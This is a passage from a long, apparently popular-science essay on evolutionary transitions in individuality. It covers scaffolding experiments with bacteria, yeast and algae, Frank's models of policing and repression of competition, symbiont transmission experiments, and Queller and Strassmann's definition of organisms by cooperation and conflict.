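Rainey describes an experiment on this problem that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in the color of their fluorescent protein, green or red, and an equal mixture looked yellow. The experimenters put mixtures in 60 wells of a plastic plate. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and discarded the rest. They then started two new communities from each survivor, each with a sample of about 100 cells in fresh medium. In the control,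 they chose the 30 parents at random. Each arm ran for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

In the control, green bacteria took over every community because they grew faster than red ones. In the other arm, the communities stayed yellow, so selection on communities had overcome the green cells' advantage within each well.

The experiment did not show that the communities had evolved a way of passing on their colour. A random sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will usually contain between 40 and 60 green ones, and the green cells then gain on the red for two days. By luck, some communities will finish closer to yellow than others. If the experimenters choose those every time, the plate can stay yellow even if no bacterium has changed. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this kind of process a *stochastic corrector*, in which chance produces some well-balanced groups and selection discards the others.

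Rainey expects that longer selection would produce real inheritance. Suppose only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent, and then a red mutant appears whose interaction with green cells raises that to half. Communities with the mutant would soon replace the others. The interaction could be physical attachment or a chemical effect of one strain on the other. The published experiment reports no such mutant, and it did not include a test of whether the colour would last after selection for yellow stopped. These gaps matter because Rainey uses the experiment to support a proposal for scaffolding joint inheritance between people and AI devices.

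### Can inheritance outlast selection?

The prediction is based on a simulation in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020). It models 1,000 groups of red and blue particles, representing two kinds of microbe. In each generation, the 200 groups furthest from an even mixture die, and offspring of the surviving groups replace them. Every new group starts with 15 particles from a single parent group.

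The number of red particles in a group changes approximately as

dR/dt = rR(1 − aR − bB)

where R and B are the numbers of red and blue particles, r is the maximum growth rate of red, a is how much each red particle holds back red growth, and b is how much each blue particle does so. Blue follows an equation of the same form. Mutations can change the growth rates and the effect that each colour has on the other.

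At the start, red particles grow at a rate of 6 and blue particles at 4, and each generation lasts one unit of time. With unchecked growth, a group that began with equal numbers would end up 88% red, a red-to-blue ratio of e², or about 7.4 to 1. When groups died at random, mixed groups vanished within ten generations. When selection favored an even mixture, most groups were still too red for the first few tens of generations, and the lineages survived only because selection kept the least unbalanced groups.

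Later, the particles changed. They grew faster, so groups filled up well before the end of each generation, and competition determined the final numbers. Blue particles evolved to have almost no effect on red ones, while red ones held blue back. In the model, a red population levels off at 1,875 particles, and a blue population on its own would reach 5,000. In the limiting case towards which evolution moves, red still reaches 1,875 when blue is present, and it holds blue to the same number. A group that starts with three red particles and twelve blue ones therefore ends up close to an even mixture, as does a group that starts with twelve red and three blue.

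Doulcier and colleagues call this a *developmental corrector* because the group reaches the same adult state from different starting points, as an embryo does. To test it, they stopped selecting groups by colour and switched off mutation. The evolved groups stayed close to an even mixture, whereas groups of ancestral particles became a single colour within ten generations. With mutation on, the evolved groups kept their mixture for more than 200 generations, though mutations eventually destroy the mechanism.

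Inheritance persisted after selection on colour ended, but much of the scaffold remained, because the simulation still kept the groups apart and started each new group from a single parent. The groups had evolved to resemble their parents reliably, but they had not evolved a way to divide or stay separate.

### When a scaffolded trait becomes permanent

Biologists who study scaffolding use the term *endogenisation* for the step in which a group begins to produce for itself what the environment used to provide. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sticky matrix that holds cells together once their surroundings no longer do.

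A trait that evolved on a scaffold may disappear once the scaffold is gone. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) modelled cells that use each unit of food either to divide or to leave for an empty patch. If a cell's tendency to divide is fixed at birth, the best value depends on how much food a patch contains. When that amount changes, the tendency evolves to the new best value, and it evolves back if the amount returns to its original level.

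The outcome can be different in a second version, where cells respond to whether other cells are present. A fully coordinated cell divides when it is alone and leaves when it is not. Each dispersing cell uses two units of food, one for the division and one for leaving, so a patch with 20 units produces ten dispersing cells and wastes no food. In patches with 100 units, full coordination is stable once it has evolved. But cells that are only partly coordinated do worse than cells that mostly ignore each other, so selection cannot produce full coordination by small steps. This obstacle is absent in patches with 20 units.

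A population that starts in large patches can therefore evolve coordination while living in small ones and keep it after returning to large ones. If it spends too little time in small patches, it may go back to its old behaviour. Variation across space can have the same effect. When the model included patches ranging from rich to poor, coordination evolved in some of the poorer ones and then spread to rich patches where it could not have started. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues call the places where coordination can start "Goldilocks zones" and suggest that transitions could begin there even if such zones were rare.

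This model explains precisely why a temporary environment could have a permanent effect. However, its groups normally contain only one or two cells, and the effect tends to disappear when groups are much larger. The patches also never go away, and only the amount of food in them changes.

### Cheating cells as a germ line

The best experimental evidence for endogenisation comes from *Pseudomonas* mats like those in the pond example. Mat-forming cells use resources to make a glue. Mutants that stop making it can grow faster while still benefiting from other cells' glue, but they weaken the mat. Rainey had suggested that these cheats, which biologists usually treat as a threat to the group, could also be its first germ line, because cells that don't stick to the mat can leave and start a new one.

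Kerr, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, using glass vials in place of the reeds. In one treatment, a lineage survived only if its mats produced cheats and the cheats' descendants then produced a new mat. In the other, mats reproduced through mat-forming cells and the experimenters excluded the cheats. Surviving lineages replaced those that failed to complete the cycle. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, a later study of the same kind of life cycle, describes a six-day mat phase followed by a three-day dispersal phase.

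This is the experiment behind the dispute over whether fitness passes from cells to groups. After ten generations, the mats in the first treatment had become better at leaving descendants. The most successful lineage had evolved a simple genetic switch between the two kinds of cell, through changes to the DNA repair gene *mutS*. Each lineage at first had to wait for a suitable mutation at each stage of the cycle, but the switch let this one produce both stages reliably. No comparable switch evolved in the lineages without cheats.

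This is a step beyond the red-and-green experiment, because the bacteria now did for themselves part of what the experimental design had originally forced on them. But they still needed the vials to keep mats apart and the experimenters to move cells from one phase to the next.

Keeping the mats apart is not enough, because their cells can still compete during dispersal. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, compared lineages that stayed separate throughout the cycle with lineages whose cells competed with each other during dispersal. The competition favoured fast cell growth over traits that helped the group. In a pond, cells from different mats would presumably meet in the water between the reeds, so this seriously limits how often the process could work in nature.

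### Snowflake yeast

Yeast normally lives as single cells that bud off daughters. In an experiment published in 2012, William Ratcliff and his colleagues grew yeast in shaken tubes of liquid, let it settle briefly each day, and transferred only what had sunk to the bottom. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days, branching clusters shaped like snowflakes had taken over in every population. These clusters form because a mutation stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers.

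These yeast clusters didn't need an outside structure to keep them apart or to reproduce. When a cluster grows large, strain breaks off a branch, which becomes a new cluster. Dying cells leave weak points where branches can break. Rainey and his co-authors cite this as co-option, because the yeast used an existing capacity for programmed cell death.

Ratcliff's group has since continued the selection. In 2023, Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported on 600 daily rounds, or roughly 3,000 generations. Clusters of yeast that could not use oxygen had become about 20,000 times larger and were visible to the naked eye. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled, which made the clusters about 10,000 times tougher. In 2025, Kai Tong and colleagues reported that yeast in the same experiment had gone from two sets of chromosomes to four within the first 50 days and had kept the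 extra sets through 1,000 days of selection.

Some differentiation has also appeared. Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection*, studied evolved populations of genetically identical multicellular yeast and found evidence that the yeast switches at random between two stable forms. A division of labour could evolve from such variation, but the two forms do not necessarily do different jobs for a common benefit.

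### From the laboratory to nature

People arranged some of the conditions in all of these experiments, but how much they arranged varied greatly. The table also includes an experiment with single-celled algae, *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, in which researchers exposed populations to predators for 50 weeks, or about 750 generations.

| Experiment | What kept groups separate | What decided which groups left descendants | What evolved |
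|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green bacteria | Wells in a plate | The experimenters' choice of colour | No new form of inheritance reported |
| *Pseudomonas* mats | Glass vials | Completing a cycle set by the experimenters | A switch between mat cells and dispersing cells |
| Snowflake yeast | Attachment between cells | Speed of sinking | Clusters that grow and break apart |
| Algae with predators | Attachment between cells | Survival among predators | Clusters of cells |

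The algae are the closest to a natural case, because nobody assigned cells to groups or chose which groups would breed. Multicellular forms evolved in two of the five populations with predators and in none of the populations without them. They also persisted in the laboratory for four years after the researchers removed the predators. But they were simple clusters, without the two-stage life cycle of the *Pseudomonas* mats.

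Together, the experiments show that microbes can take the first steps towards group reproduction within months under the right conditions, which makes it hard to argue that these steps are extremely improbable. Researchers who study scaffolding have not settled how often those conditions occur in nature. Black and colleagues think suitable environments are likely rare, which they suggest may explain why transitions to multicellular life are rare too. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues use their Goldilocks zones to explain why such individuals are nearly everywhere. Both could be right, since a rare event can have widespread descendants, but the theory is harder to test against the history of life if it can accommodate both.

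Some organisms face similar conditions. For a pathogen, each host is a separate patch of food, and the pathogen must move to a new host to persist. Black and colleagues predict that pathogens which pass through a narrow bottleneck between hosts will often have evolved a division of labour. They cite *Salmonella typhimurium*, in which some cells provoke inflammation in the gut and die from the immune response, while faster-growing cells of the same strain benefit from it. The sterile cells in the model behave much like the cells that die, but one matching case is not enough to show that living in separate patches produced the trait.

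The yeast and the algae also suggest that an external scaffold isn't always necessary, since a mutation that keeps cells together can create groups directly. Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) accept that we need explanations from both inside and outside the organism. They consider a mixed case in which cells alter their surroundings, which then act as the scaffold. If early groups arose this way, the search for natural scaffolds should include structures that microbes build as well as things that were already there, such as reeds.

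## What stops the parts of a whole from competing with each other?

A group that reproduces can still break down from within, as when cheating cells weaken a *Pseudomonas* mat. The same problem arises wherever the members of a group depend on something they share. Each can gain by taking more, but if they all do, there is less for everyone.

Parts that are close relatives may compete less because harming the group also harms copies of their own genes. Some arrangement may also make competition useless, so that a member can do better only if the whole group does. Biologists call this second mechanism *repression of competition*, and they disagree about how much it contributed to the major transitions.

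### How selfish will the members of a group become?

Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, describes a simple model of the problem. Each member has a level of selfishness z, which is the effort it puts into taking resources from its groupmates, and z̄ is the average level in its group. Without any policing, a member's fitness is

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄)

The first factor is the member's share of the group's resources, where 1 is an equal share. The second is the group's output, which falls as average selfishness rises. If every member has a selfishness of 0.1, output is 0.9, so each has a fitness of 0.9. Fitness falls to 0.1 if they all have a selfishness of 0.9.

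Low selfishness would be best for everyone, but it may not last. Relatives tend to carry the same mutations, so when one member's selfishness changes, the group's average changes too. Relatedness, r, measures how much. If r is 0.25, a mutant with a selfishness of 0.2 instead of 0.1 will typically be in a group whose average has risen by a quarter as much, to 0.125. Its fitness is 0.2/0.125 × 0.875 = 1.4, above the usual 0.9, so selfishness spreads.

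It stops spreading when a further small rise would cost as much as it gains. Suppose a mutation raises its bearer's selfishness by a small amount δ, and so raises the group's average by rδ. The bearer's share grows by a proportion (1 − r)δ/z, and the group's output shrinks by a proportion rδ/(1 − z). These balance when

(1 − r)/z = r/(1 − z)

which gives z = 1 − r. The group's output at that point is simply r.

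With r at 0.25, the stable level of selfishness is therefore 0.75, and the group produces a quarter of what it could. No member can raise its fitness by changing its own level. A mutant that lowers its selfishness to 0.71 brings the average down to 0.74, which raises output to 0.26, but its share falls to 0.96 and its fitness is very slightly below 0.25. A mutant that raises its selfishness to 0.79 also does slightly worse.

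In this model, an individual counts as part of its own group, so r is never zero. In a group of n unrelated members, r is 1/n, so a group of four has an r of 0.25, as in the example. A large group of unrelated members would waste almost everything it could produce, while a group of clones would waste nothing.

### When policing evolves

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how such groups could ever have become units. In his model of policing, members can also invest in suppressing each other's competition. If a is a member's investment, c is the cost of each unit and ā is the group's average, fitness becomes

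w = (1 − ca)[ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The members now divide a proportion ā of the resources equally and compete only for the rest. Policing also reduces the damage that competition does to the group's output. (The full model includes a cost of being selfish, which this version sets to zero.)

Policing can spread from nothing when r < 1 − c. Without policing, selfishness is 1 − r and everyone's fitness is r. A mutant that invests a small amount a in policing loses a fraction c·a of its fitness, or c·a·r. It raises the group's average policing by r·a, which raises output by r·a·(1 − r). The gain exceeds the loss if 1 − r > c.

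For example, suppose c is 0.5 and a mutant invests 0.1 in policing, which reduces its fitness by 5%. If r is 0.25, output rises from 0.25 to about 0.269, and the mutant's fitness after the reduction is 0.255, so policing spreads. If r is 0.8, output rises only to 0.816, and the reduction brings the mutant's fitness below 0.8, to 0.775, so policing doesn't spread. Output rises less in this case because close relatives already restrain themselves.

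Frank (1996) describes it as surprising that policing spreads more readily when relatedness is low. *The evolution of competition and policing* gives some evidence for this from wasps, which show the most policing in groups with the lowest relatedness. In the paper's own genetic model, however, many combinations of competition and policing give equal fitness, so populations approach Frank's predicted optimum extremely slowly.

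Policing can make members more selfish even as it raises the group's output. In the version of the model above, the stable level of selfishness with a fixed amount of policing is (1 − r)/[1 − ā(1 − r)]. If r is 0.25 and policing suppresses 80% of competition, selfishness rises from 0.75 to 1.875, because members must try harder to gain anything. Output still rises from 0.25 to 0.625, not counting the output lost to policing itself. But if policing suddenly stopped, that level of selfishness would leave the group with no output. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it burst at the surface. When selfishness itself reduces a member's fitness, strong policing can make members less selfish instead.

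Members may also differ in how much policing they do. In Frank's 1996 model, some members have more resources than others, so the same amount of policing reduces their fitness by a smaller fraction. Even small differences in resources cause the better-resourced members to do most of the policing and the others to stop.

### How organisms limit internal competition

When an animal develops from a single cell, relatedness among its cells (r) is at first 1, so the stable level of selfishness is zero. This single-cell bottleneck also separates cheats from the cells they exploit. If a fertilised egg carries a mutation for cheating, every cell in the new body will be a cheat, with no cooperators to exploit.

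Slime moulds have no bottleneck, which gives cheats an opportunity. In *Dictyostelium discoideum*, some cells die to form a stalk that holds up the spores, and Frank cites several studies that found strains that form more than their fair share of the spores. But mixing strains does not always destroy cooperation. Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues varied the make-up of groups of a social microbe and did not see the collapse they expected at low relatedness (*Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, 2022). A mechanism that prevents errors in development also happened to enforce cooperation. Repression can therefore begin as a side effect, without first evolving as policing that lowers the enforcer's own fitness.

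A *germ line* set aside early in development keeps mutant cells elsewhere in the body out of the next generation. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that animals needed this protection because mutations within a body are common enough to cause serious competition between cells. Maynard Smith replied that starting each body from a single cell had already solved the problem, since mutations are too rare to make much difference to how closely the body's cells are related.

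Frank's model helps clarify the disagreement between Maynard Smith and Buss. If mutations reduce relatedness among a body's cells to 0.999, selfishness settles at only 0.001, and policing can spread only if c is below 0.001. That favours Maynard Smith's view. But the condition applies to mutations of small effect, and a single mutation that frees a cell from all growth control can kill the animal. Buss's argument is therefore stronger for large, long-lived bodies, where such mutations have more chances to arise.

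Frank also describes models by Michod and Denis Roze that compare ways of controlling mutant cells. A germ line can reduce the number of divisions and the mutation rate in the cells used for reproduction. Cells can also monitor one another, or destroy themselves when they begin to behave selfishly. All of these controls can evolve under suitable conditions.

There may be another reason to set aside a germ line. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, reports a hypothesis by Kern Reeve and Robert Jeanne about bodies in which some cell lines mutate less than others. Cells elsewhere in the body will on average be more closely related to the line with the fewest mutations than to each other, so they should benefit most if that line does the reproducing.

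Fair *meiosis* prevents competition between chromosomes. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it normally gives each chromosome in a pair an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Some chromosomes have a better than equal chance, which biologists call *meiotic drive*. Suppose a father would normally have ten offspring, five with each chromosome of a pair. If one chromosome disables most of the sperm that carry the other, he has only eight offspring, but 90% of them inherit the driving chromosome. It leaves 7.2 copies on average instead of 5, so it spreads even though it makes him less fertile.

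A gene on any other chromosome pair still reaches half of the offspring, so it leaves four copies instead of five. A mutation there that restores fairness would therefore benefit immediately. Drive can also spread harmful mutations that lie on the same piece of chromosome, so genes elsewhere in the genome benefit further from suppressing it. Egbert Leigh, who made this argument in the 1970s, compared the result to a "parliament of genes". Frank compares fair meiosis to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. A chromosome that cannot improve its odds in meiosis can leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring.

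Inheriting organelles (compartments in the cell, such as mitochondria) from only one parent prevents competition inside the cell. Most animals get their mitochondria only from their mother. If both parents contributed, each cell would contain two unrelated populations of mitochondria, and the one that copied itself faster could take over even if it supplied less energy.

How this arrangement first spread is harder to explain. Rolf Hoekstra pointed out that keeping the populations apart makes organelles less selfish only after many generations, so it does not immediately help the cell that does it. Frank lists two possible immediate benefits. Restricting mixing may keep out parasites that invade when cells fuse, and organelles may be less disruptive when they do not encounter unrelated ones.

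Similar behaviour occurs in leaf-cutting ants, which grow fungus for food and usually keep one strain per colony. In an experiment that Frank describes, A. N. M. Bot and colleagues gave groups of ants fungus from either their own colony or another. The ants always tended their own, but they chewed up the fungus from some of the other colonies. West and colleagues suggest this behaviour evolved because incompatible strains make the garden less productive. It also happens to bring the reproductive interests of ants and fungus closer together.

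*Worker policing* stops workers from raising their own sons in place of the queen's. As described earlier, a worker bee or ant is related by 1/4 to her brothers. Her relatedness to another worker's sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If that number is n, counting each male according to his share of the offspring, it is

1/8 + 1/(4n)

If the queen has one mate, a sister's son is worth 3/8 to a worker and a brother is worth 1/4, so she gains more from her sisters' sons than from her brothers. With two mates, both are worth 1/4. With ten, a sister's son is worth only 0.15, so a worker benefits from eating her sisters' eggs if a brother replaces each lost nephew. (Frank's figures are twice as large, but the comparison is the same.)

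This matches what biologists have observed. Honeybee queens mate many times, and honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs. Workers rarely produce males in species whose queens mate many times, but sometimes produce many in species whose queens mate once. However, Frank points out that this kind of policing only shifts reproduction from one class to another. It makes the colony more productive only if workers respond by putting less effort into eggs and more into the colony, and in 2003 he knew of no direct evidence that they do.

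### When suppression fails

Cancer shows how far internal competition can go even in an animal with a bottleneck and a germ line. The mutations that make a tumour grow are absent from the animal's eggs or sperm, so, as Bourke explains, the tumour and the rest of the body no longer have the same fitness interest. Most tumours die with the body, but selection within it still favours cells that divide faster, even if they later kill the animal and themselves.

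Frank concludes from this that the faster the parts can evolve compared with the whole, the more their competition can harm it. A human body lasts for many cell generations, so mutant cells have more time in it than in a short-lived animal. Humans also have far more cells than mice, yet the two species get cancer at roughly the same rate, a puzzle Richard Peto raised in the 1970s. Leonard Nunney suggested that larger and longer-lived animals have evolved stronger controls on cell growth. If so, controls evolve to match the threat, and a low cancer rate doesn't show that a large body had little conflict to suppress.

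The transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils also escape the limit that the germ line normally imposes. Their living cells pass from one animal to another, through mating in dogs and biting in devils. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* adds several independently evolved transmissible cancers in marine bivalves, such as clams and mussels. None of these cancers depends on its host's reproduction, so selection does not favour sparing the host.

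### Partners that are not related

Relatedness cannot restrain the partners in an egalitarian transition, so competition between them depends on how a partner reaches its next host. A partner can pass from a host to that host's offspring (*vertical transmission*) or to unrelated hosts (*horizontal transmission*).

As an illustration, suppose a microbe lives inside an animal. If it is restrained, the animal has two offspring that could inherit it, and if it exploits the animal, only one. But exploitation also produces more microbes that can leave, so it raises the number of unrelated hosts the microbe can reach from one to three. Now suppose that a proportion v of infected animals live where only vertical transmission is possible, and the rest live where only horizontal transmission is. The average number of new hosts for each type is

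restrained: 2v + 1(1 − v) = 1 + v

exploitative: 1v + 3(1 − v) = 3 − 2v

| Proportion vertical (v) | Restrained microbe | Exploitative microbe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 4/5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, restraint does better only when more than two thirds of transmission is vertical. If exploitation allowed the microbe to reach only two unrelated hosts instead of three, restraint would do better above one half. A change in the opportunities to leave a partnership can therefore make it more or less harmonious, even if the benefits each partner offers stay the same.

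The calculation assumes one strain of microbe per host. If several strains share an animal, they may compete to get into its eggs, and Frank's first model applies again, with r now measuring relatedness among the microbes. West and colleagues therefore look for both vertical transmission and symbionts that are clones of each other in this kind of transition. Symbionts that meet both conditions can spread only by helping their host reproduce. Mitochondria and the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside aphids come close to this.

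Insects often reduce the competition further by letting only some of their symbionts into their eggs, which Frank compares to a germ line. A bacterium elsewhere in the insect can then leave copies only through its relatives in the eggs, so it depends on the insect breeding successfully. If the insect sets aside a random sample of symbionts for its eggs early in development, no strain can gain by fighting for a place.

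### Experiments with viruses and algae

In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested how transmission affects the harm viruses do to their hosts, using viruses that infect the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. These viruses slow a cell's growth without killing it. They can pass to both daughter cells when it divides or leave it and infect others. More harmful viruses had the advantage when they could infect new cells, but selection favoured the least harmful ones when they could spread only through cell division. The science journalist Carl Zimmer reports that viruses restricted to spreading this way became much milder within a few dozen generations.

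Few natural partners use only one route, so a later experiment combined them. Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, made the virus f1 alternate between periods of strictly vertical transmission and periods when it had to infect new cells. The vertical periods were eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. In the treatment with shorter vertical periods, the virus had to infect new cells more often, and it evolved to produce more copies of itself and do more harm. This supports the main assumption in the calculation above, that a partner can increase its spread to new hosts only by taking more from the host it has.

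In 2006, Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox experimented on a more complex partnership, between the upside-down jellyfish *Cassiopea xamachana* and the algae inside it, which supply it with food from photosynthesis. In one treatment, the algae passed only from a parent jellyfish to its buds. In the other, they had to leave their host and infect a new one (horizontal transmission). The horizontally transmitted algae began to turn into parasites. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left it in greater numbers, while their hosts grew less and produced fewer buds.

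The jellyfish result is especially relevant to transitions because the partnership was beneficial to begin with. In nature, however, these algae mostly reach young jellyfish through the water. If such horizontal transmission were enough to make a partner harmful, the partnership should have collapsed long ago, so something else must be keeping the algae useful.

One possibility is that hosts treat good and bad partners differently. West and colleagues give the example of legumes, which provide more resources to the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen. Some squid eliminate bacteria that fail to produce light. These *sanctions* can maintain cooperation even when the microbes come from many sources, although West and colleagues doubt that they suppress conflict enough for a transition.

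The link between transmission and harm can also be less direct than the calculation implies. A virus may benefit its host in one setting and harm it in another, as *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* found. The infected bacteria that evolved to grow fastest came from cultures that allowed both routes of transmission. The viruses from those cultures no longer helped the original strain of bacteria, so the hosts had probably adapted to the viruses.

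Comparisons among species support the general pattern. West and colleagues cite a study of many bacterial lineages in which the change from parasite to beneficial partner was correlated with the loss of horizontal transmission. The correlation does not show which change came first, but in the experiments with viruses and jellyfish, the researchers set the route of transmission and the partners changed afterwards.

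### How much does active repression matter?

Frank calls repression of competition the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection. West and colleagues think it played a limited part in most transitions that joined members of the same species. Their main evidence is that these transitions began only in clones and monogamous families, which had little or no competition to suppress. They add that complete repression is hard to evolve. A little policing may bring a large benefit, but each further increase brings less, so selection will often favour only partial repression.

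They make an exception for policing in ants, bees and wasps. They propose that monogamy allowed these insects to become eusocial, and that some queens later evolved to mate many times. This lowered relatedness among the workers, which would have prevented eusociality from evolving in the first place. Once the insects were eusocial, however, lower relatedness led the workers to police each other, which completed the transition.

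Bourke agrees that the cells in the first multicellular groups had no conflict, because these groups were small clones that had gone through few cell divisions. But he adds that this was possible only because the cells had inherited controls on earlier conflicts, such as restraints on genes that copy themselves around the genome, fair meiosis, and the inheritance of organelles from one parent. On this view, repression played no role at the origin of multicellularity partly because it had already brought those earlier conflicts under control.

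Bourke disagrees mainly with Jacobus Boomsma, and mainly about insect colonies. In a 2022 book, Boomsma argued that conflict had a minimal role in the origin of either kind of transition. He reasoned that when two parents commit to each other for life, a helper is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Bourke replies that this equality settles only one of the choices a young female faces. The table gives Bourke's values for insects in which both sexes have two parents, such as termites.

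| Choice | Whose young she gains by each option | Conflict with the rest of the family? |
|---|---|---|
| Help at home or leave to breed | Siblings (0.5) or her own offspring (0.5) | No |
| Develop as a worker or as a queen | A sister's offspring (0.25) or her own (0.5) | Yes |
| Give up mating or keep the chance to replace the queen | Siblings (0.5) or her own offspring (0.5) | Yes |

The second choice rests on the assumption that a colony has room for only so many queens, so a female who becomes a worker lets a sister breed in her place. In the third, the young female loses nothing by taking over, but the old queen would get grandchildren, related to her by 0.25, instead of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. In a clone, relatedness is always 1, so none of the choices causes conflict. Bourke concludes that a family is less like a body than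 Boomsma's argument requires.

Early workers could have replaced their queen only by mating with a male from outside the group. Boomsma holds that eusocial colonies with distinct castes arose only from groups closed to outsiders, which would have prevented this. Bourke calls that hypothesis novel but doubts it. Females of many solitary bees and wasps mate while still living at a nest, and worker bumblebees still have the organ for storing sperm. This indirect evidence shows that conflict over the queen's position was possible, but doesn't establish that it was important.

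Bourke's case is stronger for what happened after colonies had formed. Boomsma thinks that conflict in a closed colony affects how it divides its resources, for example between males and females, but not how well it acquires them. In *Melipona* bees, however, between 5% and 14% of females develop as would-be queens instead of workers, which West and colleagues call wasteful. In some other species, workers kill the queen and raise their own sons. Controlling such conflicts could make colonies larger, and in a large colony each worker has less chance of taking over and more to gain from helping. Bourke suggests that this feedback kept helping worthwhile, even when conditions outside the colony varied, for long enough that workers became permanently different from queens.

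The disagreement is partly about when a transition is complete. Boomsma places completion at the point where workers become permanently committed to their role. Bourke places it later, when the colony is as integrated as it will get, which leaves more time for repression to act. The disagreement is also partly about evidence. Bourke notes that lineages with uncontrolled conflict may have died out, so we cannot infer from the harmony of the survivors how much conflict had to be overcome. West and colleagues seem right that high relatedness was necessary to start these transitions, but that does not show it was enough to complete them.

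The role of repression is less clear in mergers of different species. West and colleagues think it may be unimportant there too, because when partners are clonal and inherited from a parent, there is no conflict to repress. But they acknowledge that biologists lack a formal theory of what removes conflict in these cases. Frank gives repression a larger role in what he calls *domestication*, in which a powerful partner controls how the weaker one moves, mixes and reproduces. The weaker partner's fitness interests may then come to match those of the stronger partner because the stronger partner has removed the alternatives.

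## How much cooperation and how little conflict makes an organism?

No whole completely suppresses competition among its parts. Some chromosomes still bias meiosis in their own favor, and honeybee workers still lay eggs, which other workers destroy. If an organism had to be free of all conflict, there would probably be no organisms. Biologists who define organisms by their internal harmony therefore have to decide how much conflict to allow and how much cooperation to require.

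David Queller and Joan Strassmann set out the best-known definition of this kind in *Beyond society* (2009). They propose that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have very little conflict. *Organismality* is the degree to which something fits this description. Queller gives his reason in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University news release. He thinks adaptation distinguishes living things from nonliving ones, so the concept of an organism should centre on it. An eye, for example, benefits the whole animal, and it could hardly have evolved if the animal's cells had spent their effort competing.

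Queller and Strassmann define an organism by how much its parts actually cooperate and conflict, not by what the parts might gain by behaving differently. Honeybee workers have a potential conflict with their queen over who produces the males, but policing keeps the actual conflict low, so the colony counts as an organism. Queller and Strassmann treat genetic similarity, mutual dependence and shared reproduction as possible explanations of cooperation, and leave them out of the definition.

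### Cooperation and conflict on separate axes

Strassmann argues that the opposite of high cooperation is no cooperation, rather than conflict. Two animals that ignore each other neither help nor harm, while people in a city do a lot of both. She and Queller therefore plot groups on a chart with cooperation on one axis and conflict on the other, which gives four regions.

| | More conflict | Less conflict |
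|---|---|---|
| **More cooperation** | *Societies:* a human city; legumes and their root bacteria | *Organisms:* a mouse; a honeybee colony; a Portuguese man-of-war; a fig and its wasps |
| **Less cooperation** | *Competitors:* a lion and a gazelle | *Simple groups:* a clone of aphids; a cattle egret and a buffalo |

The aphids in a clone descend from one female that reproduced without mating, so they are genetically almost identical and have no reason to fight. But in most species they feed on the same plant and do little to help each other. A cattle egret catches insects that a buffalo disturbs as it walks, which does the buffalo no harm. A city depends on enormous cooperation, but Queller and Strassmann consider it "far too full of conflicts" to be an organism. The man-of-war, which looks like a jellyfish, is a colony of many small animals, each specialised for a task such as catching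 food or keeping the colony afloat.

A group can become an organism by reducing conflict or by increasing cooperation. On Queller and Strassmann's account, honeybee colonies came from societies that reduced conflict, while the alga *Volvox* and social aphids (clones in which some members defend the rest) came from simple groups that added cooperation. This may explain part of the disagreement over how much repression of competition has mattered, since only the groups that began as societies had much competition to repress.

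### Traits an organism can lack

Biologists have used many other traits to recognise organisms. The historians Scott Lidgard and Lynn Nyhart found 23 criteria for individuals or organisms in two centuries of literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*. Queller and Strassmann surveyed a wide range of groups and concluded that several of the most common criteria are not essential. One of these is *genetic co-transmission*, in which the partners' genes pass to the next generation together.

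| Trait | Counterexample | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical contiguity | Honeybee colony | The bees have separate bodies |
| Indivisibility | Honeybee colony | It divides when it swarms |
| Clonality or high relatedness | Anglerfish mates | The fused male and female are not close relatives |
| Development from a single cell | The slime mould *Dictyostelium* | Separate amoebae gather to form it |
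| Co-transmission over one generation | Bobtail squid and its light-producing bacteria | Young squid do not inherit the bacteria |
| Co-transmission over the long term | Fig and fig wasp | Their lineages have not always stayed together |
| Separation of germ line and body | Redwood | It does not set aside reproductive cells early in life |
| Membership in one species | Aphid and *Buchnera* | The partners are an insect and a bacterium |

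Most of these counterexamples come from Queller and Strassmann's slides. The redwood example is an inference from its high rank on their chart and from how plants grow. Like the oak described earlier, a redwood has much less of a germ line than an animal does. Mergers of different species also lack a reproductive division of labour.

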